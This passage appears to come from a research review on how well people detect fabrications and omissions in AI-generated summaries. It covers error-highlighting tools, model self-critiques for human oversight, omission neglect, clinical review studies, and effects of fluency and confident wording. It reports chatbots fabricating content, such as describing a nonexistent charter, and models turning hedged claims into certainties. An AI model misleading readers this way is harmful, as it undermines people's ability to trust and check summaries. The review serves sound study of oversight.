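Some aids also mark suspected errors. GenAudit compares each sentence of a summary with the source, highlights unsupported words in red, suggests corrections, and links supported claims to their evidence. In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on summaries of BBC news articles in which a language model had planted small errors, such as a changed number or name. Checkers had three minutes per summary. Across 96 summaries, half of them shown with the tool's suggestions, they found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it.

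This is a real gain, but it comes from an unusual group of readers, the four of 23 applicants who had done best at finding errors. The researchers fixed the time in advance, so the experiment could not show whether the tool saved any. They also reported no false alarm rate for the checkers, so part of the improvement could in principle come from marking more text.

It is also unclear from the results how often the checkers caught errors that GenAudit missed. When the researchers evaluated the tool separately on natural errors in summaries of BBC articles, it found 55% of the wrong words, and nearly everything it flagged was wrong. If it did equally well on the planted errors and the checkers accepted every flag, they would have found about 54% of the wrong words it missed, somewhat fewer than the 62% they found unaided. If the tool flagged only 40% of the wrong words, its average across several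 kinds of document, the checkers would have found about 65% of the rest. They may therefore have read unflagged text less carefully than they did without the tool, or just as carefully. To find out, an experimenter would have to score flagged and unflagged errors separately.

Do and colleagues tested a simpler version, coloring the words of the Beyoncé answer from red to green according to how well the source supported them. All six designs raised trust, and three made accuracy easier to judge. Here the change in trust was partly sensible. The 17 people who had thought the answer accurate lowered their trust when they saw its errors marked, while the others, who had already rated it lower, gave the system credit for marking them. However, the researchers had assigned the colors by hand, so participants never saw a false claim colored green.

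In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI wanted a way for people to supervise models on tasks that are hard to judge unaided. They trained a model to write short criticisms of summaries, then asked paid labelers to find as many faults as they could in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms. The labelers had the source text, typically a couple of thousand words long, and no time limit.

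In the most informative part of the experiment, labelers checked summaries in which other labelers had deliberately included a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labelers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and those with the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. The criticisms had little effect on how long people took. The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each reported fault was genuine, and the share they accepted barely changed, from 73% to 71%. Most of the extra faults began as the model's suggestions, but this steady share shows that labelers were not just copying whatever it wrote. Many of the criticisms concerned missing content, which newer tools also target, such as the prototype for legal depositions in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026).

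Later research shows that the effect of a model's help depends on whether it criticizes a claim or supports it. A mistaken criticism can lead a reader to reject something sound, while an explanation supporting a false claim gives the reader a reason to accept an error. In experiments by Si and colleagues in 2024, which Irons and colleagues discuss, people checking factual claims became more likely to believe false ones when a language model had written a convincing explanation for those claims. Explanations of both sides reduced this effect but did not remove it.

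*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In the paper's own experiment, 5,151 people saw chatbot answers with various signs of confidence or sourcing. The signs slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was right. In interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that", which suggests that such signs can discourage checking.

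### False alarms

Readers who check a source also report errors that are not there. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied hotel highlights, one-line summaries that a language model writes from a hotel's description to attract travelers. They paid 124 crowd workers to compare highlights with descriptions and mark any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Company experts then examined 60 of the marked spans, 20 of each kind, and found no error in 32.

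Precision in that sample was therefore 47%. The experts examined equal numbers of each kind of error, but the workers had reported some kinds more often than others, so precision across all the marks might differ somewhat.

The problem was worse for longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers assumed information was missing when they could not find it quickly. The instructions encouraged them to use the search function, but a search for exact words often fails on a paraphrase. If a highlight describes a hotel as "steps from the beach" and the description gives the distance to the shore in meters, a search for "beach" finds nothing, and a worker could mistake the supported claim for a fabrication.

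Carelessness may explain some of the false alarms too. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks hidden in the task, even though passing earned a bonus. At least one of the checks contained a glaring error, so the bonus may have encouraged people to mark more errors. But in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with three retrieved paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, against 9% for people who could search the whole article. Failure to find the right passage would also explain this difference, because the evidence for some of the rejected answers was probably in a paragraph the first group never saw.

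Even skilled checkers disagree about what counts as an error. Krishna and colleagues had two selected proofreaders correct the same summaries. The proofreaders' agreement on which words to change, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The hotel workers, who judged the highlights in pairs, agreed far less. This disagreement is a problem for any experiment on natural errors whose answer key comes from hired annotators. If half the errors in the key are not real, a perceptive reader who passes over them will be scored as having missed them.

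False alarms also take up a reviewer's time. The experts judged that two of the 60 marked spans could lead to a compensation claim or serious damage to the company's reputation, and that another 26 were errors of low or medium importance. A reviewer checking every marked span would have investigated 30 for each serious error. After enough fruitless searches, people may well start accepting doubtful claims without checking them.

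### Why ordinary readers probably catch fewer errors

A source helps readers catch errors only if they open it. Irons and colleagues excluded any article for which a participant had not opened the support or, in the passages and explanation groups, had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who did this for two or more of the three articles. The catch rate of 74% therefore describes readers who opened the article, and Warren and colleagues note that people often leave source links unopened.

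Suppose half of all readers open the article and catch 74% of the errors. The other half rely on what sounds plausible and catch 25%, the share of minor fabrications that Nahar and colleagues' participants caught without a warning. Overall, readers would catch about half of the errors.

Other conditions in these experiments also made errors easier to catch. Errors were frequent, most participants were looking for them, and the sources were mostly short: a paragraph, a news article or a 300-word note. Labelers in the study by Saunders and colleagues had longer texts and caught only 27% of the planted flaws unaided, even though they were told to take as long as they needed. However, those flaws were also designed to be harder to detect.

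The limit applies to readers like the participants, and a professional could exceed it. A doctor who knows the patient may notice at once that a diagnosis is wrong, and Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators to be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation. But checking can be slow even for experts. The clinical specialists who verified summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically took 10 to 25 minutes for a 150-word summary and its 300-word note, though part of that time went to checking links and proposing corrections. Most people can read 300 words in under two minutes, so a reader who needed that much certainty about a short note would do better to read the note instead of the summary.

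## Experiments on missing content

When a summary omits something, it gives the reader no doubtful sentence to check against the source. The head teacher's summary of the roof inspection reads equally well whether or not the engineer's memo banned assemblies, so nothing in it prompts the head teacher to ask about a ban. Fox and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI models that check whether a note is missing anything, because an omission "leaves no text to point at".

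Readers who know the type of document can notice some omissions without the source. A summary's conclusion may refer to an examination that the summary never describes, or an expected section, such as a patient's allergies, may be missing. But roof reports don't usually include a ban on assemblies, so a head teacher who has never seen the memo has no particular reason to expect one.

### What a reader can infer from silence

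The absence of a fact from a summary is still evidence about whether the fact exists. Suppose a fact of some kind exists with probability p and that, if it exists, the summary includes it with probability q. Suppose also that the summary never invents such a fact. Silence can then arise in two ways. Either the fact exists and the summary leaves it out, which has probability p(1 − q), or there is no such fact, which has probability 1 − p. Given the silence, the probability that the fact exists is

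p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

If one inspection report in five restricts the use of a building, p is 0.2. If summaries include 90% of such restrictions, a report whose summary mentions none still has a 2.4% chance of containing one. If summaries include only half, the chance is 11.1%. A head teacher who assumes that summaries include 90% of restrictions when they include only half underestimates the risk by a factor of more than four.

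| Chance that the summary includes the fact if it exists (q) | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If a summary doesn't mention a fact, the odds that the fact exists are multiplied by 1 − q, the summary's omission rate. When a summary is nearly complete, a small mistake about its completeness therefore causes a large relative error in the estimated risk. Someone who thinks a summary includes 99% of restrictions when it includes 90% is wrong by only nine percentage points about completeness but underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of about ten.

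The risk also grows with the number of kinds of fact a reader cares about. If there are ten unrelated kinds, each with a p of 20%, and the summary mentions none of them, the chance that at least one exists is 22% when q is 90% and 69% when q is 50%.

Readers cannot learn from summaries alone what q is, the probability that a summary includes a given point from its source. People discover an omission only when someone reads the source or something goes wrong, and many omissions go unnoticed. The value of q also varies with the type of content, since a model may nearly always include the main finding but often drop the conditions attached to it. Readers therefore have to guess, and psychological experiments suggest that many behave as if q were close to 1.

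### Judging only by what is there

Consumer psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for the tendency to overlook missing information. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1992 experiment in which people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera as highly, and as confidently, after reading a few favorable facts as after reading many. Their judgments became more moderate only when something made them aware that important information was missing.

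The 2003 paper adds three experiments on why this happens. In the first, 171 students spent 90 seconds reading four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and the others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The experimenters then took the comments away and asked which features matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. The experimenters had assigned the comments at random, so students with settled standards would have listed about equal numbers from each set. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles came closer to equal numbers, with 2.22 and 1.78, but such a small group gives only weak evidence.

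In the second experiment, 83 students read about a car with three good features and an attractive price. Those who read only about this car rated it 1.29 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, while those who also read about another car, described by six different good features, rated it 0.66. The second description probably reminded them of what the first had left out, though the first car may also have looked worse by comparison.

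The third experiment tested a possible remedy. Ninety-eight students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100% of importance among the features on a list. Students whose list had nine features and a line for "all other attributes" gave 34.7% to the three they had read about. Students whose list had only those three and the same extra line gave them 80.8%, which left 19.2% for everything else about a car, compared with 65.3% in the first group. The students with the longer list also rated the car much lower, at 0.31 compared with 1.65. Just seeing the names of the missing features made them more cautious, although they learned nothing new about the car. The longer list did not significantly change their confidence.

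Some of this behavior may be sensible. People normally mention what matters, so the students could have taken the comments as a guide to which features are important. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that this would not explain why knowledgeable students behaved differently. The assumption is even more natural with a summary, which is meant to select what matters. But the assumption is only as reliable as the selection, and a reader who relies on it cannot independently check what the summary left out.

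A larger experiment tested whether people notice when they are missing information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans on Prolific to recommend whether a school whose water supply was drying up should stay where it was or merge with another school. The control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Two other groups read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

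The arguments people read strongly affected what they recommended. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who had read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. Yet people with half the arguments considered their information just as adequate as the control group did. The difference between the average scores was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02, and the standard deviation was 0.14. People with half the arguments also felt as competent to decide as the control group and were slightly more confident, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

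Half of the readers who had seen only one side's arguments were then shown the missing ones. About two-thirds of them kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds to bring the overall share in favor of merging close to the control group's. These readers' average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no way of knowing that arguments were missing, and that a made-up school may not have seemed important to them. Their scale measured whether participants found the information relevant and trustworthy as well as sufficient, so a short, believable article could score well. Participants said they still had questions and were fairly curious to read a second article, but those given half the arguments reported about as many remaining questions as those given all of them. A reader's sense of being well informed is therefore poor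 evidence that a summary is complete.

*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people notice omissions unprompted more often when a judgment concerns the near future than the distant future, and when they think in concrete terms. Noticing a gap may not be enough, however. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) reports that people who realize information is missing often fill the gap with a guess, and that the guess makes them more confident. A head teacher who notices that the summary doesn't mention assemblies might reason that a gym safe enough for classes must be safe enough for an assembly.

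All of these experiments used product descriptions or a news article, and none of the participants had a fuller document to compare the text with. The results explain why a reader might not look for omissions, but they cannot show how many omissions a reader would find by looking.

### Clinicians with the record in front of them

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well clinicians notice missing content in medical summaries. The CARE tool flags source sentences that seem important but are missing from a summary, and summary sentences that the source may not support. The researchers tested whether these flags help reviewers, and the reviews without flags show how clinicians do unaided.

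Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents, for 75 reviews in total. The documents were consultation transcripts and hospital records, each paired with a summary by a language model. They were randomly assigned to appear with flags (37 reviews) or without them (38). The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted source sentences they considered important but missing, and edited the summary. To determine which omissions counted as correct answers, a language model used a human-written summary as a guide to label the source sentences that belonged in a good summary, then identified which of those were missing from the summary under review.

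| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Each clinician separately | 70%, 63%, 20% | 71%, 76%, 33% |
| Omissions that either the clinician or the tool marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Precision of the clinician's highlights | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Sentences highlighted per review | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Fabricated sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
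| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Unaided, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in the key, and one of them found only a fifth. They had the source open, knew they were looking for missing content and spent more than 11 minutes on each document. Fox and colleagues call 50.4% an optimistic upper bound, which seems fair because reviewers in everyday practice have less time and are not told to look for omissions.

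Even that figure may overstate how well the clinicians did, because they highlighted so much. Only about five of the 33 sentences they marked per review were omissions according to the key. Bedi and colleagues report times of 11.4 minutes per review and 8.4 seconds per source sentence, which imply that a typical document had about 80 sentences and that the clinicians highlighted around 40% of them. Marking 40% of the sentences at random would catch around 40% of the omissions. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the clinicians' standard for what a summary should contain was quite different from the one used in the key. If so, the 50.4% reflects that disagreement as well as oversight.

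The 79.0% figure with flags counts every omission that the tool flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed with the flag or even looked at it. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten percentage points, to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The published breakdown shows no sign that the flags made clinicians neglect the rest of the document. The tool flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found a further 22.3% that it had missed. By subtraction, they highlighted about two-thirds of the flagged omissions and about half of the unflagged ones, and they also found about half when they had no flags at all. But the flagged and unflagged omissions may have differed in difficulty, and three clinicians are too few to settle the question.

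The flags made no measurable difference to the finished summaries. A language model relabeled 70 of the edited versions, and by its labels, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians evidently did not always add a missing sentence when it was highlighted. The experiment did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, and it used an earlier version of the tool.

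### Whether omissions are harder to catch than fabrications

Several recent papers suggest that omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) says they are harder to detect because there is "no fixed set of claims ...", though its argument is mainly about software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites simulation studies but says only that omissions may be especially difficult to identify, since the clinician has to recognize that something is absent. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that routine review can easily miss omissions. The reasoning is plausible, but none of these papers compares how often people catch the two kinds of error.

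There is good evidence that software detects omissions less reliably than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI checker on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was added or altered content, the checkers scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the version. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The checkers ran without step-by-step reasoning. A different model did better on omissions but still had a large gap between the two kinds of error.

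Fox and colleagues collected the human results they could find but did not test people themselves. The most relevant is a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. By Fox and colleagues' account, the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the objective errors. The other results each cover only one kind of error. Two physicians who judged whether clinical texts contained an incorrect statement were right 81% and 69% of the time, but these figures measure the accuracy of their judgments, not the share of errors they caught. Twelve radiologists found 62% of missing words on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, but a missing word often leaves a visibly broken sentence. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show which kind of error is harder to catch.

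Clinicians in the CARE study encountered omissions and fabrications in the same documents. Without flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the fabricated sentences. These rates measure different things, because clinicians were explicitly asked to highlight omissions, whereas a fabrication counted as caught only if they changed the sentence. Some of those changes were probably incidental, since one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch. With flags, clinicians edited 51% of the flagged sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, which also suggests that many edits had little to do with detecting errors.

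The two experiments that cover both fabrications and omissions show no clear difference in how often human reviewers catch them. One reason may be that the two kinds of error require similar searches when the reviewer has the source. A reviewer must read the whole memo to confirm that "1987" is fabricated, and also to discover the ban on assemblies. The fabrication does show the reviewer what to look for, but this helps only if the reviewer decides to look. Reviewers who barely consult the source will miss most errors of either kind, and this alone could make the catch rates similar.

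Readers without the source almost certainly find omissions harder to catch than fabrications. The readers Nahar and colleagues tested caught some fabrications from the text alone because they sounded wrong. Most omissions do not make a summary sound wrong, though exceptions include the missing words that radiologists found and gaps in a standard format. The closest to a direct test is the school experiment, in which people given only half the arguments felt no less well informed than people given all of them.

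Doctors' edits to AI drafts provide another comparison, though an uneven one. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. The researchers then audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication and six omissions.

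The fabrication described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The catch rate was high, but it comes from a single error, and each physician had already written a note about that patient by hand.

For the omissions, the researchers looked at the handwritten notes instead of the edited drafts. Of the 36 relevant notes (six cases, six physicians), 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. This result shows what physicians leave out when they write notes themselves, not how often they notice omissions in a draft, so it cannot be compared with the five out of six.

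Other results from the same experiment suggest that the physicians did not edit mainly to fill gaps. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note was written, rated the unedited drafts at 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the edited versions at 4.23. Editing raised the score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each edited note, compared with about 70 seconds on a handwritten one, so they were probably cutting and correcting the existing text. But the handwritten notes scored lowest for completeness, at 4.03, so an AI draft with omissions can still contain more than the note a busy doctor would have written.

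### When experts disagree about what is missing

Song and colleagues interpret the 21 matching omissions as a sign that the missing items were unimportant, since something most doctors leave out may not belong in the note. But doctors who spend about a minute on a note may also forget things that matter, and in 15 of the 36 notes a physician did think the item worth recording. The counts fit either explanation, and to choose between them, someone has to decide what the notes should have contained.

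Experts often disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important. Lin and colleagues built a tool that learns from doctors' past summaries which parts of a hospital record matter, then lists important sentences that a new summary lacks. Two board-certified clinicians independently judged the tool's top ten suggestions for each of 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 suggestions meaningful omissions, but both did for only 71. These counts imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45, which is moderate agreement. Another system used a language model to rate importance. Of its 250 suggestions, at least one clinician considered 83 meaningful omissions and both did for 17, and kappa was only about 0.2.

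The choice of answer key can therefore double or halve a reader's score. A reader who found exactly the 71 omissions that both clinicians confirmed would have a catch rate of 100% if the key required both to agree, and 50% if one was enough. Each clinician agreed with about two-thirds of the omissions that the other confirmed. They did not have to find these omissions themselves, because they were shown each suggestion with a short explanation of its context. Bedi and colleagues report better agreement between two clinicians who labeled 46 documents, who scored 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for consultations on a similar measure. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would probably score well below 100% against a colleague's key.

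Deciding whether a summary covers a fact seems easier than deciding whether the fact matters. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians whether 300 source sentences were reflected in a summary, and the clinicians agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.65. Importance depends more on context. Fox and colleagues showed a physician coauthor ten missing facts that their system had graded as critical. The physician agreed that one was critical at first, and that six were after reading the system's reasons. One was a cough, which the physician had graded as peripheral until reading in those reasons that the patient also had signs of a possible blood clot in the lung.

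The physician considered the omission of a pulse examination from the note less important because the pulses had been normal, and said that absent pulses would have been critical. That makes sense to someone who knows the result, but a person who has only the note cannot tell whether the doctor found normal pulses, found none or never checked.

The share of AI-written notes found to have something worth reporting also depends on how researchers tell reviewers to judge them. It ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% in related work that Fox and colleagues describe. If notes had to include everything in the conversation, almost any useful note would count as faulty. The therapists' notes that Hossain and colleagues studied contained about one word for every 13 spoken in a session, and most of what the therapists left out was presumably unimportant.

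An experimenter can avoid much of this disagreement by first defining the reader's task and listing the facts it requires. Listing facts also appears to help with detecting omissions. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested improved when they listed the facts in a conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods found only 37% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6%. The students who saw a full list of car features became more cautious about a short description. Neither result comes from people reviewing summaries, but a reader could try something similar by writing down questions before reading. A head teacher who first asks whether Friday's assembly can go ahead will find that the summary mentions only classes, and so has a reason to open the memo. The method would not reveal a hazard that the head teacher had not thought to ask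 about.

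## Experiments that vary fluency, confidence, length and time

Few experiments on AI-written text have varied how fluent the text is, how confident it sounds, how long it is, or how much time readers have to check it, while keeping the error the same.

### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use the idea of processing fluency to explain why people might scrutinize smooth text less. Familiar things are usually easy to take in, so people treat ease as a sign of familiarity. They also treat familiarity as a sign of truth, perhaps because other people probably believe a claim that sounds familiar. On this account, anything that makes reading easier, such as a clear typeface, can make a statement seem truer. Experimenters can therefore vary fluency by changing the typeface and keeping the words the same.

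Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used color to vary how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Students judged statements true more often in strong colors, such as blue and red, than in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. They judged the fainter statements true about half the time. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Having seen a statement before typically has an effect of 0.49. If a reader's threshold for marking errors rose by 0.13 standard deviations, a catch rate of 40% would fall to about 35%.

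Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, later tested whether ease of reading affects the detection of errors. They gave 32 students two questions. One was how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. The other was a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. About half the students read both questions in a plain black font, and the others read them in a grey script that imitates brush strokes. Song and Schwarz warned all the students that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and told them to write "can't say" for those.

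With the plain font, 15 of 17 students answered "two", and one wrote "can't say". With the script, eight of 15 answered "two" and six wrote "can't say". But the script also reduced the share who correctly answered "Switzerland" to the question without an error, from 88% to 53%. In a second experiment, 60 students read a question that said Joshua, rather than Jonah, was swallowed. With the plain font, 47% named a whale or a fish, compared with 23% with the script. The script again reduced the share of correct answers to the question without an error, but this difference could have been due to chance.

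These results do not support making summaries hard to read. If one question in ten were distorted and the changes from the first experiment held, the script would prevent three or four wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 31 right ones.

Later research has cast doubt on the evidence for this theory. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. Its meta-analysis suggests that the effect of color contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

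The related idea that a difficult font makes people think more carefully has held up less well in replications. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled the best-known experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports a similar failure for logical reasoning, with an effect of 0.64 standard deviations in the original study and −0.03 in the replication. None of these studies used the Moses question, but Song and Schwarz explain their result by much the same mechanism. Their evidence comes from 92 students who each answered one distorted question.

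People may also be able to unlearn their trust in easy text. According to *Reversing the Truth Effect*, people rely on ease because they have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. After a learning phase that reversed this relationship, participants' judgments reversed too. Someone who reads summaries at work might learn that smooth writing is no sign of accuracy, but only by finding out which summaries were wrong.

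In all of these experiments, fluency depended on how easily people could see the words or recall having seen them. A language model's fluency comes mainly from how it builds sentences. Testing this kind of fluency would require two versions of a summary with the same errors, one smooth and one awkward. Martindale and Carpuat's survey of machine translation came fairly close to this design, but it measured trust rather than how many errors people caught.

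### Brain responses to missed fabrications

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, to study what happens when people notice a fabrication. Twenty-seven people, mostly students, viewed photographs for six seconds each. After each photograph, they read a one-sentence description, word by word, and judged whether it matched. A small AI model had written the descriptions, and the researchers chose 60 with a fabrication and 60 without.

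Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. Their accuracy on fabrications ranged from 86% to 91% depending on the type, which suggests a catch rate of about 88% and, given the overall accuracy, a false alarm rate of about 20%.

Fabricated words that participants caught produced stronger brain responses than accurate words did. The difference appeared within about a tenth of a second and was present in each later period the researchers analyzed. Responses to fabricated words that participants missed did not differ significantly from responses to accurate words. Software trained on the recordings could distinguish caught fabrications from accurate words, scoring between 0.80 and 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For missed fabrications, it scored between 0.49 and 0.53.

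Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent fabrications do not trigger the mental processes people use to verify facts. But they did not vary fluency, so their experiment cannot show that people would have noticed the same fabrications in clumsier sentences. The experiment is also weak evidence that missed fabrications produce no brain response. At a catch rate of 88%, each participant missed only about seven fabrications and caught 53, and an average of seven recordings is nearly three times as noisy as an average of 53. The stronger brain response to caught fabrications may also be a result of noticing the error rather than the cause.

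Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly in *Plausibility as Failure* that people recognize fewer errors as answers become more plausible and fluent. Three evaluators, all members of the research team, judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Some questions in the last round were about things that do not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. They also tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor.

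These observations are a good source of hypotheses, but they do not test the effect of fluency. The questions and scoring forms changed from round to round. The researchers also did not vary how well an answer was written while keeping its errors the same, so an evaluator might have missed an error because the prose was smooth or because the error was subtle.

The evidence about plausibility is better, because Nahar and colleagues compared minor and major fabrications. But plausibility depends on what a sentence claims, not on how easily it reads, so a fluent sentence can still make an implausible claim, such as that the sun is violet.

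### Confident wording

Experimenters can vary confidence more easily than fluency, because adding or removing a few words is often enough. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of whole responses. They had several language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained certain kinds of error, including false statements and misrepresentations of the material in the request. For comparison, the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

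In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers marked fewer false statements and misrepresentations than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. Some of the responses were summaries in the strict sense, which are rarely studied in this field, but Hosking and colleagues do not report them separately in their main results.

The models wrote a new response for each tone, so the experiment did not hold correctness constant. When told to be cautious, they refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%. The researchers excluded refusals, but the remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing the workers' marks with the researchers' marks adjusts for differences in the number of errors, but not in how hard the errors were to see.

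The gap also combines two kinds of mistake by the workers. The share of responses they mark is

share marked = (share wrong × catch rate) + (share sound × false alarm rate)

If 20% of responses contain an error, and workers mark half of these and 5% of the error-free responses as wrong, they mark 14% of all responses. With the other rate unchanged, this total falls to 11% if they catch only 35% of the errors or wrongly mark only about 1% of the error-free responses. An assertive tone may therefore have led workers to miss more errors, raise fewer false alarms, or both.

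*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) isolates the effect of the short phrase a model uses to introduce an answer, reporting how often people relied on the answer as the phrase varied.

| Introduction to the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

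All of the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance, though the difference between 4% and 96% clearly is not. People pay close attention to such phrases, but this helps them catch errors only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested hedges with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

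*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, examines whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. The model's internal confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is right, but its default explanations conveyed this poorly, and people overestimated the model's accuracy. The researchers also tested explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty, then used only the results for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence in each answer.

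With this selection, people's confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy for all three models tested. People also got better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Their confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the model's own. The researchers made the selection after collecting the responses, so participants never used a system that adjusted its wording.

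In signal detection terms, if a model always sounds confident, its tone doesn't indicate which statements are errors, so it can only change how willing readers are to mark statements as wrong. If the model sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, its wording can also help readers tell wrong statements from correct ones.

### Hedges that disappear

A hedge in a summary can express doubt stated in the source or the model's own uncertainty. If an engineer's memo says that the rust on a roof is probably superficial, a summary that keeps "probably" passes on the engineer's doubt. "The memo may say that the rust is superficial" would instead express uncertainty about what the engineer wrote. The experiments by Kim and by Steyvers concern the model's uncertainty about its own answers. A summary can lose the engineer's "probably" even if the model is quite certain about what the memo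 says.

Language models often make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. The researchers used another model to judge whether the original or the rewritten sentence expressed more certainty.

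| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 38–64% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44–75% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24–38% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 13–27% |

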